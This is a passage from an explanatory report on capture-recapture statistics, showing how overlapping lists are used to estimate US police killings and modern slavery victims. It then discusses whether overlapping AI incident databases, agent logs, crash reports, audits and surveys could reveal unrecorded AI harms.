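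The FBI's file can be used to estimate what share of killings the program recorded. Of the 3,385 killings in the file, the program had recorded 1,681, or 49.7%. If it recorded the same share of the killings that were not in the file, then its 3,620 records are 49.7% of all killings, and the total is about 7,290.

In symbols, n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the unknown total. The reasoning above assumes that one list's coverage of the other list is the same as its coverage of all cases:

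m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m = 3,620 × 3,385 ÷ 1,681 ≈ 7,290

Together, the lists contained 5,324 different killings, so the estimate implies that another 1,966 were on neither. A smaller overlap would have produced a larger estimate. If the lists had shared only 1,000 killings, the estimate would have been about 12,250.

### Why the published totals are higher

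Banks and colleagues' lower estimate was 7,427 rather than 7,290 because they applied the formula separately to groups defined by age and race, then added the results. Grouping matters when some deaths are easier to record than others.

Suppose police kill 1,000 people in cities and 1,000 in the countryside. Two lists each record 80% of the city deaths and 20% of the rural ones, without influencing each other. Each list has 1,000 deaths, and they share 640 city deaths (80% of 80% of 1,000) and 40 rural ones. If we combine the two groups, the formula gives 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 680, or about 1,470 deaths, well below the true total of 2,000. The estimate is too low because both lists consist mostly of city deaths, so their large overlap makes them look more complete than they are. We get the correct total by applying the formula to each group separately, which gives 1,000 city deaths and 1,000 rural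 ones.

Coverage also varied by race. According to the assessment's tables, published by the Office of Justice Programs, the program had recorded about 41% of the white people in the FBI's file, 52% of the Black people and 61% of the Hispanic people. The share of the program's records that also appeared in the FBI's file rose in the same order. Applying the formula to each racial group in those tables gives a total of about 7,440, so race alone can account for the increase.

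Coverage also varied widely between states, and grouping by age and race would not correct for this. Banks and colleagues estimated that the program had recorded 72% of killings in five states (Arizona, California, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Texas), compared with 49% nationally. Estimating each state separately would have been difficult because many had few deaths. In 2011, Arkansas, Iowa and Minnesota each had killings on both lists but no matches between them, so the formula would have divided by zero.

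The higher published total, 9,937, allows for killings by police agencies that appeared on neither list. The lower total is based on the assumption that these agencies killed nobody.

To estimate how many agencies were missing from both lists, the assessors applied the same formula to agencies instead of deaths. The program had recorded killings from 1,261 agencies, and the FBI's file had recorded killings from 881. From the overlap, they estimated that the true number of agencies with killings was about a third higher than the number on at least one list. They then raised the number of killings by the same proportion.

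This probably adds too many deaths. Agencies on both lists averaged 5.2 killings, while those on only one averaged 1.5, and Banks and colleagues thought the missing agencies were probably more like those on only one. The estimate may also count some of the missing agencies' killings twice, because the formula had already added deaths that were on neither list. Banks and colleagues therefore presented 9,937 as an upper limit.

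### Matching records without names

The formula requires the number of killings that appear on both lists. The FBI's file has no names, so the assessors had to use other details to decide whether two records described the same person, a task known as record matching.

They compared two records only if the police agency, year and person's sex matched. They then scored each pair on date and age, which together made up two-thirds of the score, and race, which made up the other third. Sharing a common race earned fewer points than sharing a rare one, because it was more likely to be a coincidence.

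The assessors treated a pair of records as a match if the race was the same, the dates were within 30 days and the ages were within five years. They allowed these wide margins because the FBI's file gives only the month in which an agency reported the killing, and its ages tend to cluster around multiples of five.

Many records had no partner that close. The software either paired each of these at random with a possible partner, favouring those with higher scores, or left it unmatched. Suppose the program had a record of a 34-year-old man killed in March, and the only FBI record with the same agency, sex and year was of a 45-year-old killed in July. The software might pair them on some runs and not on others. The assessors ran the process 1,000 times and averaged the results.

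On average, 1,112 of the 1,681 matches met the strict test. The rest were less certain, and one program record was paired with as many as 24 different FBI records over the 1,000 runs. But the estimate of the program's coverage varied by less than two percentage points between runs, so the random choices had little effect on the result. Every run used the same matching rules, so comparing the runs could not reveal whether those rules were right.

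Stricter rules would have given a much higher total:

| Matches accepted | Killings on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All matches, as in the assessment | 1,681 | 7,290 |
| Only matches with a probability above 50% | 1,270 | 9,650 |
| Only matches that met the strict test | 1,112 | 11,020 |

(These totals use the simple formula, without grouping by age and race.)

Some of the uncertain matches must be correct, so rejecting them all would go too far. But the choice of matching rule can change the estimate by thousands of deaths. It may also have affected the comparison by race. The program's records of Hispanic people overlapped more with the FBI's file than its records of white people did, but that difference came entirely from less certain matches. Under the strict test, the records of Hispanic people were slightly less likely to match.

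Missing a true match makes the total too high, because one death then looks like two deaths, each on a single list. If the assessors found only 90% of the true matches, they divided by a number that was 10% too small, which made the total about 11% too large. The correct overlap would have been about 1,868 and the correct total about 6,560. False matches make the total too low. If 10% of the 1,681 matches were wrong, the correct total would be about 8,100.

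Differences in agency codes probably caused the most missed matches. Of the program's unmatched records, 82% had no FBI record with the same agency, sex and year, so the software never compared their dates or ages. The FBI assigns a killing to the town where it happened, so if the officer came from another town and the program listed that officer's department, the two records could never match. Banks and colleagues could not tell how large the errors from agency codes were, or whether they made the total too high or too low.

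### What the formula assumes

Correct matching is one of several assumptions behind the estimate.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same places, dates and kinds of case | One list includes an extra year | Too high |
| Every match is correct | The matching misses true pairs | Too high |
| | The matching pairs different people | Too low |
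| Neither list has duplicates or cases that don't qualify | One person appears twice under different spellings | Too high |
| The lists are independent | A case on one list is more likely to be on the other | Too low |
| | A case on one list is less likely to be on the other | Too high |
| Every case has the same chance of being on a given list | Both lists tend to miss the same kinds of case | Too low |
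| | Each list tends to miss what the other finds | Too high |

The formula does not require the two lists to have equal coverage, although Banks and colleagues also include this as an assumption. It works just as well if one list has 90% of the cases and the other has 40%.

The FBI's category of justifiable homicide is narrower, but its file still shows what share of justifiable killings the program recorded. If the program recorded the same share of other killings, the estimate for all killings is still correct.

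A more serious problem is a death that has no chance of appearing on either list, perhaps because the police concealed it and nobody else knew. The formula estimates missing cases from recorded ones, so it cannot account for deaths like this.

The assessors were less worried about these problems because they only needed to know whether the program recorded enough killings to be worth continuing, not the exact total. They expected unequal chances of inclusion to make the estimated total too low, which would make the program look more complete than it was. If the program appeared to record only half of all killings even with this bias, it was too incomplete to be a census.

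### How dependence changes the total

List dependence means that a case's presence on one list makes its presence on the other more or less likely. It can arise because the people who compile the lists share information. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, suggests that when someone reports a death to the police and labour inspectors, the doctor who examines the body probably also learns that it happened at work and writes this on the death certificate.

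The lists can also be dependent even if their keepers share no information. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, mention that hospital records and death certificates are both more likely to include severe cases of cancer. In contrast, two clinics that serve different neighbourhoods will have few patients in common, so a person on one clinic's list is less likely to be on the other's.

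Statisticians often measure dependence with an odds ratio. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among the killings that the program recorded, 1,681 were in the FBI's file and 1,939 were not, so the odds of being in the file were 1,681 ÷ 1,939, or 0.87. Among the killings that the program missed, 1,704 were in the file and an unknown number, u, were not. The odds ratio compares the two:

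odds ratio = (1,681 ÷ 1,939) ÷ (1,704 ÷ u)

If the lists are independent, the odds are the same whether or not the program recorded the killing, so the odds ratio is 1. Solving for u gives 1,966, the same answer as before. If the odds ratio is 2, u doubles to 3,931. In general, the number of unseen killings is 1,966 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Killings on neither list | Total over eight years | Average per year |
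|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 983 | 6,307 | 788 |
| 1 (independent) | 1,966 | 7,290 | 911 |
| 2 | 3,931 | 9,255 | 1,157 |
| 3 | 5,897 | 11,221 | 1,403 |

The two lists can't show which row of the table is right. They provide three numbers: the killings on both lists, those only on the program's list, and those only in the FBI's file. Every row fits those numbers perfectly. The rows differ only in the number of killings on neither list, which nobody observed.

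Sun and colleagues suggest giving a range instead of choosing one value. A researcher confident that the odds ratio lies between 1 and 3, for example, could put the total between 7,290 and 11,221, and then widen that range slightly to allow for chance. The range is only as reliable as the researcher's reasons for the limits on the odds ratio, but readers can see those limits and disagree with them.

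### The dispute over police killings

Banks and colleagues expected dependence to cause little bias, if any. They reasoned that reporting a death to one system could make an official more or less likely to report it to the other, and neither system consistently received reports first, so they thought the effects would largely cancel out.

Patrick Ball and Kristian Lum, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), disagreed. The group estimates deaths in wars and under repressive governments, usually by comparing three or more lists. In *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* (Ball and Lum, 2015), they argued that some killings are more visible than others. The assessment had found that 26 states relied solely on the media to identify deaths for the program, and a killing that attracted reporters was probably also more likely to be reported to the FBI. Ball and Lum called the estimate of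 928 killings a year (7,427 divided by eight) a "bare minimum".

HRDAG's *Violence in Blue* (2016), an essay by Ball, explains how this could happen. If bystanders film a killing, the police know that the FBI will hear about it, so they have little reason not to report it. If nobody sees a killing and the victim's family is afraid of the police, neither the FBI nor the press may hear about it. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and the formula gives a total that is too low.

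This account is more convincing than the assessors' because it does not require one report to influence another. In a shorter version of the assessment, published in October 2015, Banks and colleagues also acknowledged that the lists were not independent, because some state coordinators had used the same reporting systems that supplied the FBI. According to the paper, the assessors adjusted for such problems, but grouping deaths by age and race would not remove the effect of a shared source.

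Other factors could have made the lists overlap less than expected. Maryland, for instance, had not taken part in the program by 2009, but its police reported killings to the FBI, so those deaths could appear on only one list. Ball and Lum's point about the media is also weaker for the early years, because the figure of 26 states describes how coordinators worked in 2011. Positive dependence still seems more likely, but its size is hard to judge.

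### Borrowing dependence from other countries

With three lists, researchers can measure some of the dependence directly. The third list includes some deaths that the other two missed, so researchers can see whether those two tend to miss the same people. They still have to assume that the pattern holds for deaths on none of the lists.

There were only two lists of American police killings, so Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, measured dependence between lists using HRDAG's data on killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. Each country had three to five lists. They divided the data by region and period, dropped groups with too few records, and calculated an odds ratio for every pair of lists. Dependence was positive for most pairs in every country, from 68% of pairs in Syria to 93% in Kosovo.

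They then applied each of these odds ratios to the American figures. The results varied but were typically about 10,000 killings over the eight years, or 1,250 a year. That total corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4 and would mean that 47% of the killings were on neither list, compared with 28% in the government's estimate.

Lum and Ball consider Colombia the closest comparison because one of its lists came from the national police and another from media and non-governmental reports. The results were also similar whichever country they used. But all five countries had experienced armed conflict, and the people compiling lists there faced different dangers and had different political loyalties from American officials, so the odds ratio for the United States could be higher or lower. Lum and Ball present their work as a test of how much the government's estimate depends on assuming that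 the lists are independent, and it is more persuasive as a test of that assumption than as a measurement of the true total.

Lum and Ball's figure of 10,000 is very close to the assessors' upper estimate of 9,937, but the match doesn't confirm either figure because the two adjusted for different things. The assessors added deaths at agencies that had reported nothing, while Lum and Ball corrected for dependence and left those agencies out. Lum and Ball say that including those agencies could raise the total by up to another 30%, to about 1,625 a year. In *Violence in Blue*, Ball gives a "best guess" of 1,500 a year, which he says is not a true estimate.

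The government's estimates for individual years all fall between about 870 and 1,000, even though the program recorded far more killings in the later years. This is encouraging, because a good estimate should not rise just because officials search harder. But it does not establish that the lists were independent. If the odds ratio were 2 in every year, the totals would range from about 1,100 to 1,350, and that much variation is also plausible.

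### Comparing news reports with death certificates

Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) used a better pair of lists in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*. They compared the 2015 deaths in The Counted, the Guardian's tally based on news reports, with those that the National Vital Statistics System had classified as police killings from death certificates.

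They first removed 60 of the 1,146 deaths in The Counted because those deaths did not fit the official category. The 60 included six cases of domestic violence by officers and most deaths in which a police car had accidentally hit someone. That left 1,086 deaths.

The Counted also had names, so Feldman and colleagues could look for each person in a national index of death records. They required the same first name, a similar surname and a birth year within one year of the expected one, and then checked the date and state of death. They found 991 people, or 91%. Officials had classified 444 of these deaths, about 45%, as police killings. Feldman and colleagues assumed the same percentage for the 95 people they could not find, and so added 43 of them to the overlap.

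| | Classified as a police killing in official statistics | Not classified as a police killing |
|---|---|---|
| In The Counted | 487 | 599 |
| Not in The Counted | 36 | 44 (estimated) |

The estimate of 44 comes from the same formula (599 × 36 ÷ 487, rounded). Adding it to the recorded deaths gives an estimated total of 1,166. The Counted recorded 93% of these and the official statistics 45%.

Independence is more plausible here than in the 2015 assessment because the two lists miss deaths for different reasons. The Counted missed a death if no news outlet covered it or the Guardian's staff did not find the story. The official statistics usually missed one because a coroner or medical examiner had not mentioned the police on the death certificate, and news coverage does not normally affect how the certificate is filled in. Nearly half of the deaths that Feldman and colleagues found in the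 index were classified as assaults, often after a police shooting that had been in the news.

The lists are unlikely to be completely independent, though. Journalists and coroners both rely on information from the police, who may withhold it from both. Both lists may also miss a larger share of deaths that did not involve a gun. Officials misclassified 86% of these deaths in the matched records, compared with 53% of gun deaths. News reports may miss more of them too, as they did with accidental deaths in the government's redesign study.

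Dependence matters much less in this case because one of the lists is nearly complete. An odds ratio of 2 would double the unseen deaths from 44 to 89 but raise the total by only 4%, to 1,211, compared with 27% in the 2015 assessment. Even an odds ratio of 5 would raise the total for 2015 to only about 1,343 deaths, and The Counted would still include 81% of them.

Feldman and colleagues ran a similar test but misread a number in Lum and Ball's paper. They described 0.93 as the strongest dependence between any two lists and attributed it to Syria. In Lum and Ball's table, 0.93 is the share of list pairs in Kosovo that had positive dependence, not the strength of that dependence. Feldman and colleagues entered it into their model as the logarithm of an odds ratio, which makes the odds ratio about 2.5 and the total 1,233.

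They called this the maximum plausible number of deaths, which the figure of 0.93 can't support. By luck, though, an odds ratio of 2.5 is close to the 2.4 implied by Lum and Ball's total of 10,000, so the test is still a reasonable one. (Feldman and colleagues also gave Lum and Ball's annual estimate as 1,500, and changed it to 1,250 in a *Correction* (2017).)

The result for 2015 does not settle the dispute about the earlier period. The number of people killed by police each year had risen by about a quarter by 2015 if it was 928 in the earlier period, and had fallen slightly if it was 1,250. Either is possible, and no list from those years was complete enough to show which is right. The 2015 result does make Ball's guess of 1,500 look high, since killings would have had to fall by more than a fifth by 2015.

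### What a narrow confidence interval leaves out

Feldman and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 1,153 to 1,184 deaths. This narrow range reflects only how much the estimate would vary if the assumptions were correct and only chance determined which deaths reached each list.

The interval does not include the uncertainty about the 95 people whose records could not be found. If officials had classified 33 of those deaths as police killings instead of 43, the total would be about 1,191, which is outside the interval. An odds ratio of 2 also puts the total outside it.

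The gap is much larger for the earlier data. Assuming the two lists were independent, Lum and Ball estimated that between 1,831 and 2,131 killings were on neither list. With an odds ratio of 2, the number would be 3,931.

Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. If both lists were 100 times as long and overlapped in the same proportion, the interval would be about a tenth as wide relative to the total, but the estimate could be just as wrong because the odds ratio would still be unknown.

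*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that this problem applies to any number of lists. Every method has to assume something about how recorded cases relate to unrecorded ones, and the data can't test that assumption. Two models can fit the recorded cases equally well and give totals that are arbitrarily far apart. Researchers therefore have to justify the assumption from what they know about how people compiled the lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that researchers who can't do this should not publish an estimate from those lists.

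## Whether overlapping AI databases can reveal unrecorded harms

The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor overlap, so researchers could in principle match their entries and use capture-recapture to estimate how many AI incidents all three have missed. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, and pooling the databases does not provide one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, credited each incident to a single database, so its totals don't show how many incidents were in two or all three.

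Estimating unrecorded harms from the overlap between databases would take only simple arithmetic, but the databases are far from independent, and many AI harms have almost no chance of entering any of them.

### Counting the missing actions of AI agents

The closest published work counts agents' actions rather than incidents. Several computer systems may log what an AI agent does, and each log can lose entries. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether the overlap between incomplete logs reveals how many actions are missing from all of them.

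Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and, for 15 to 45 seconds of each run, shut down the software that carried the logs. Each run left three records: an agent-side log, a server-side log, and the final state of the system, including changed files and sent messages. The test system also kept a complete count, so Theodoro could check the estimates against it.

With all three records, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures lowers the figure to 90%. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The same outage had removed entries from both logs, so they agreed with each other and looked much more complete than they were. The final state still showed many of the actions missing from the logs because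 it did not depend on the same software.

The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro increased by a fifth the loss of actions that left no trace in the final state. The intervals barely widened, but the share containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%.

AI incident databases are more like the two logs than the full set of three records, because the databases all depend heavily on the news. Also, nobody has a complete count of AI harms to check an estimate against.

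### Shared sources and copied entries

Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many sources. A widely reported harm can enter both, as well as AIAAIC, while a harm that no journalist covers will probably enter none of them. This positive dependence makes the estimated total too low.

Database maintainers also copy entries from one another, which has the same effect. *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) describes this happening with lists of people killed in Syria. Ball's organisation, HRDAG, received updated versions of several lists. Sometimes the overlap between two lists rose sharply from one version to the next, and the new entries on one exactly matched entries on the other. One of the groups confirmed that it copied records the others had published. This is a sensible way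 to build a complete list, but some of the overlap between lists then comes from copying.

Researchers can remove copied entries if each list records where its entries came from. They could do this for the incidents that AIAAIC submitted to the AI Incident Database, but copying in the other direction is harder to detect because AIAAIC keeps its contributors' details private. Removing copies also doesn't correct for the overlap that arises when two editors separately read the same article.

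Sometimes it is best to abandon the estimate. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) planned to compare its dataset of aviation accidents with two well-known accident lists and estimate how many accidents all three had missed. But it had already imported both lists into the dataset, so it would have been comparing the dataset with parts of itself. It dropped the estimate and concluded that modelling the dependence between the sources could not fix it. The Agent Incident Registry would have the same problem, since it used existing incident databases as sources.

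### Mismatched definitions and entries

An estimate can be too high if the databases use different definitions of an incident. For example, the OECD monitor includes general stories, and unless researchers remove them first, the formula counts them as incidents that the AI Incident Database missed.

Researchers would then have to match the entries. For AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, they could compare little beyond the descriptions and the few other fields that Agarwal and Nene found in both. Software can help with the search. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a system that searches the AI Incident Database for incidents similar in meaning to a new report.

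Matching entries across databases is harder because databases divide events differently. A dozen related crashes might be one entry in one database and twelve in another. Anyone comparing the databases has to choose a common unit before interpreting the overlap.

Similar events are also easy to confuse. In one set of simulations, Theodoro matched agents' actions by their effects instead of by an exact identifier. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 40%, because different actions with the same effect looked like one action. Two deepfake scams with unnamed victims could likewise be mistaken for one.

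Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it. They might partly cancel out, but nobody could tell by how much.

### A hidden group of harms

Even if researchers solved all these problems, the estimate could still be far too low. In a hypothetical year, AI systems cause 1,000 harms. Of these, 300 are newsworthy, and each has a 60% chance of entering each of two databases. The other 700 are obscure, and each has a 2% chance. The databases do not copy from each other, they use the same definitions, and every match between them is correct.

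| | Newsworthy | Obscure | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| On each list | 180 | 14 | 194 |
| On both lists | 108 | 0.3 | 108 |
| On at least one list | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| On neither list | 48 | 672 | 720 |

(These are averages. In about three years out of four, no obscure harm would be on both lists.)

The two-list formula gives 194 × 194 ÷ 108, or about 348 harms. Since the lists contain 280 different harms, the estimate implies that they missed 68, when they actually missed 720. Each list appears to cover 56% of the harms but actually covers 19%. The estimate would also look precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 320 to 380.

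The estimate is so low because nearly all the overlap comes from newsworthy harms. Without the obscure harms, the formula would give 300, and adding 700 of them raises the estimate by only 48.

Lum and Ball raised the same problem about police killings, but the difference in visibility is much larger here. To get the right total by adjusting for dependence, a researcher would need an odds ratio of about 11, compared with the 2.4 implied by their estimate. Odds ratios of 1 to 3, a range that might seem cautious, would give totals of 348 to 483.

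Applying the formula separately to each group would not solve the problem either, even if researchers knew which harms were obscure. It would give the correct total of 300 for newsworthy harms, but no possible overlap would give the correct total of 700 for obscure ones. With 14 obscure harms on each list, the formula would give 196 if the lists had one in common, less if they had more, and no estimate if they had none, because it would divide by zero. Grouping works only when the lists cover every group reasonably well.

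The numbers in this example are invented, but 2% may be too high for some harms. For chatbots' bad replies to users with suicidal thoughts, the 2024 figures from Mengesha and colleagues imply a chance of about one in a million.

### What a third list adds

With three lists, a recorded case can be on one, two or all three, which gives seven combinations that researchers can count. In a log-linear model, the logarithm of each count is a sum of effects. Some effects reflect how many cases each list contains, and others reflect how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other.

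The full model has eight unknown quantities and only seven counts, so researchers have to assume something. They usually assume that the odds ratio between A and B is the same for cases on C as for cases that are not on C. The number of cases on none of the lists is then:

unseen = (A only × B only × C only × all three) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

In the example, a third database with the same chances of recording each harm would bring the number of recorded harms to 322. Each database would have about 42 harms that the others missed, each pair would share about 43 that the remaining database missed, and about 65 would be in all three. The formula gives about 60 unseen harms, for a total of about 380. The true number of unseen harms is 678, so the third database barely helps.

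A third list of a different kind could help much more. Suppose an audit finds a random 20% of all harms, whether or not they are newsworthy. It would find 200, of which about 56, or 28%, would already be in the first two databases. The 280 harms in those databases must therefore be about 28% of the total, which gives the correct answer of 1,000. Theodoro's final-state record was useful for much the same reason, because it could show actions that had disappeared from both logs.

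Latent-class models divide the population into hidden groups, each with its own chance of appearing on each list, as in the example. But Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that the data can determine such a model only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so two groups require at least four lists. Even with four databases like the first two, only one or two of the 700 obscure harms would appear on more than one list, too few to estimate the group's size. Researchers also wouldn't know how many groups there were.

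The estimate depends on an assumption about the unseen cases, however many lists there are. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter, using four lists of civilians killed in Kosovo in 1999 that together contained 4,400 deaths. If two of the lists are independent, the two-list formula gives 1,528 × 685 ÷ 108, or about 9,690 deaths. The usual assumption for log-linear models gives 16,941 deaths from the same records.

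Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because both lists came from interviews with refugees in similar places, and neither project tried to include or exclude people whom the other had interviewed. But they acknowledge that one project chose its interview locations partly based on reports of abuses, which could make the lists dependent. Modest dependence would raise the estimate to about 12,900.

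It is hard to think of a comparable argument for the AI databases. The available evidence suggests strong dependence between them, but its size is unknown. By the standard Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues set, nobody should publish an estimate of the total number of AI incidents based on these lists.

### The dispute over modern slavery

Statisticians have already argued about a similar use of the method. In 2014 the British government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in the United Kingdom in 2013. The estimate was based on lists kept by the police, local authorities, charities and others, which together contained 2,744 people, only 221 of whom were on more than one list. It was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

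In 2019 Whitehead and colleagues criticised studies of this kind, and researchers who had worked on some of them replied. The two groups disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound and the estimates stable and accurate. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Binette and Steorts (2021) looked for a way to test the method without knowing the true number of victims.

Binette and Steorts tested the estimates on groups whose size they knew. For example, local authorities had recorded 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. Binette and Steorts set the local authorities' list aside and used the overlaps between the other lists to estimate how many people were on it. They did this with 11 lists from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia. The best method, a log-linear model, typically gave estimates about 15% too low, and its 95% confidence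 intervals contained the true number 90% of the time. A latent-class model gave estimates about 40% too low, and its intervals contained the true number 60% of the time.

Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, and the results are good evidence that the method has some value. But everyone in the test was known to at least one organisation, so the test could not include people hidden from all of them, who are the people the method is supposed to count. The same test on AI databases could show whether the method can use the OECD monitor and AIAAIC to recover the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Success would be reassuring about harms that reach the news but would provide little evidence about obscure ones.

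Binette and Steorts' other results are less encouraging. A slight change in a statistical threshold widened the range for the United Kingdom from 10,000–15,000 victims to 10,000–30,000. They also showed mathematically that differences in visibility, which make a two-list estimate too low, can make an estimate from three or more lists either too low or too high. In one model where the lists missed three-quarters of all cases, moderate differences in visibility halved the estimate. Adding a third list reduced the error considerably, but adding three more made almost no difference.

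The critics were therefore right to distrust any single figure. Looking for lists from different sources is a better response than looking for a more elaborate model. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) points out that researchers who count animals can design their surveys to be independent, but those who use existing human rights lists usually have no such control.

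### Where separate lists might exist

Automated-vehicle crashes are the most promising case. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and police write their own reports on crashes they attend. Companies learn about crashes from their vehicles, while police usually learn about them from a call, so the two lists depend much less on the news. A crash also has a time, a place and an identifiable vehicle, which makes it easier to match records between the lists.

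Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match are less suitable. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented only a little over a dozen cases by 2026, too few for a useful estimate. Researchers might compare lawsuits with public defenders' files, but some defendants never learn that police used the software, so neither list would connect their arrest with AI.

New reporting systems could eventually create more lists to compare. Under the mixture of compulsory and voluntary reporting that CSET recommends, a company and a user might independently report the same harm, and such overlap would help estimate how many harms went unreported. Whoever received the reports would have to keep the originals separate, because merging them on arrival would erase the record of which harms both sources had reported.

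A feasible first study would count injury crashes involving driverless taxis in one state over one year. Researchers would take one list from the companies' reports to the regulator and another from police records. Since an officer might not note that a car was driverless, they would search the police records for vehicles registered to the taxi companies. They would probably need to ask for exact times and locations missing from the public versions of the reports.

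Before comparing the lists, the researchers would publish their definition of a crash, their matching rules and the odds ratios they considered plausible. Two people would then independently judge the uncertain matches. The researchers would apply the formula separately to minor and serious injuries, because a serious crash is more likely to be on both lists.

Positive dependence would remain likely, since a company may be more careful to report a crash when it knows that police attended. But dependence has little effect on the estimate if one list is nearly complete, as The Counted was in 2015. The companies' list could be nearly complete too, because their sensors should detect most crashes. If companies reported 200 crashes and police reported 120, with 110 on both lists, the formula would give a total of 218. Positive dependence with an odds ratio of 3 would raise this to only about 235.

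The study would be useful even without an estimate of the total. In this example, police recorded ten crashes that the companies did not report, and a regulator could ask why. Mengesha and colleagues treat vehicle crash filings as authoritative enough to give a total directly, and this comparison would test that assumption.

### Bounds, audits and surveys

For most other AI harms, researchers will need a different approach.

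| Method | What it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | A minimum, or a range under stated assumptions | The range may be too wide to use |
| Random audits of company logs | The number of harms visible in the logs | Needs access, and is expensive for rare harms |
| Population surveys | Harms that people noticed but did not report | People may not know that AI was involved |

The simplest bound is the number of distinct confirmed cases across all the lists, which is 280 in the hidden-group example. This minimum is valid however dependent the lists are, but a maximum requires an assumption about the missing cases. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using bounds to compare the harm from more and less automated systems. The range widens as the assumed share of unreported incidents rises, which reflects the greater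 uncertainty. If most harms go unreported, the range may be too wide to show which kind of system is more harmful.

Researchers could also estimate only the number of cases that have at least a chosen chance of being recorded, a proposal that Manrique-Vallier and colleagues describe. In the example, 348 is a very poor estimate of all harms but a reasonable estimate of the 300 newsworthy ones. A researcher could publish it as an estimate of AI harms likely to reach the news, provided that nobody then quotes it as the total.

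A random audit avoids the problem of visibility. For example, a lender's AI model might assess 500,000 applications a year. If auditors reviewed 2,000 of them at random and found 40 wrongful refusals, or 2%, this would suggest about 10,000 wrongful refusals in the year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7,000 to 13,000. This estimate doesn't depend on whether applicants complained, or even knew that a model had assessed them.

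Audits are much less efficient for rare harms. If the auditors found no wrongful refusals among the 2,000 applications, there could still be as many as 750 in the year. They could use software to flag suspicious cases and review more of those, but they would also have to review some unflagged cases, or the audit would miss every harm the software did not flag.

Srivastava and Sah consider partnerships with the organisations that use AI the most direct way to get such data. But a company may choose which records outsiders see, as OpenAI did when it set the dates for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Auditors should therefore draw their own sample from the full set of logs and check that no logs are missing. Logs may also not show what happened next. For example, auditors can see that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but often can't tell whether the user followed it.

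Researchers can use surveys to learn what happened to people afterwards, and they don't need a company's permission. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI providers for harms that incident reports can't capture because they are too common, like non-consensual sexual deepfakes, or private. But respondents can't report harms they don't know about, such as a biased credit decision, and researchers can't interview people who have died.

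Surveys also tend to overestimate rare harms. If a harm affects one adult in 1,000, a survey of 10,000 people will include about ten victims. If only 0.5% of the others wrongly say they were affected, they will add about 50 false cases. Follow-up interviews could remove many of these. Interviewers could also ask the real victims whom, if anyone, they had told, which would show where their cases had dropped out of the record.

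## Turning counts into rates and trends

Even a complete count of AI harms would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because a rise might only mean that people were using it more. With an incomplete count, a rise might also mean that journalists and editors had found a larger share of the cases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things, which multiply together:

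recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, such as conversations or miles driven.

### How a count can double while AI becomes safer

In this invented example, a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. A database records 50 cases in the first year and 100 in the second. The table gives three possible explanations for the increase.

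| | Medical conversations | Harms per million | Harms | Chance of being recorded | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Second year, if use grew and the chatbot improved | 40 million | 50 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, if only press coverage grew | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if only the chatbot got worse | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

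If a chatbot improves so that each conversation is half as risky, but people have four times as many conversations with it, twice as many people will come to harm. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot would care about the risk per conversation, while a hospital treating the victims would care about the number of people harmed.

Something similar happened with driverless cars. The US road safety regulator recorded 537 incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, based on crash reports that companies must file. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The count nearly doubled, but the rate fell by 42%, from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.5.

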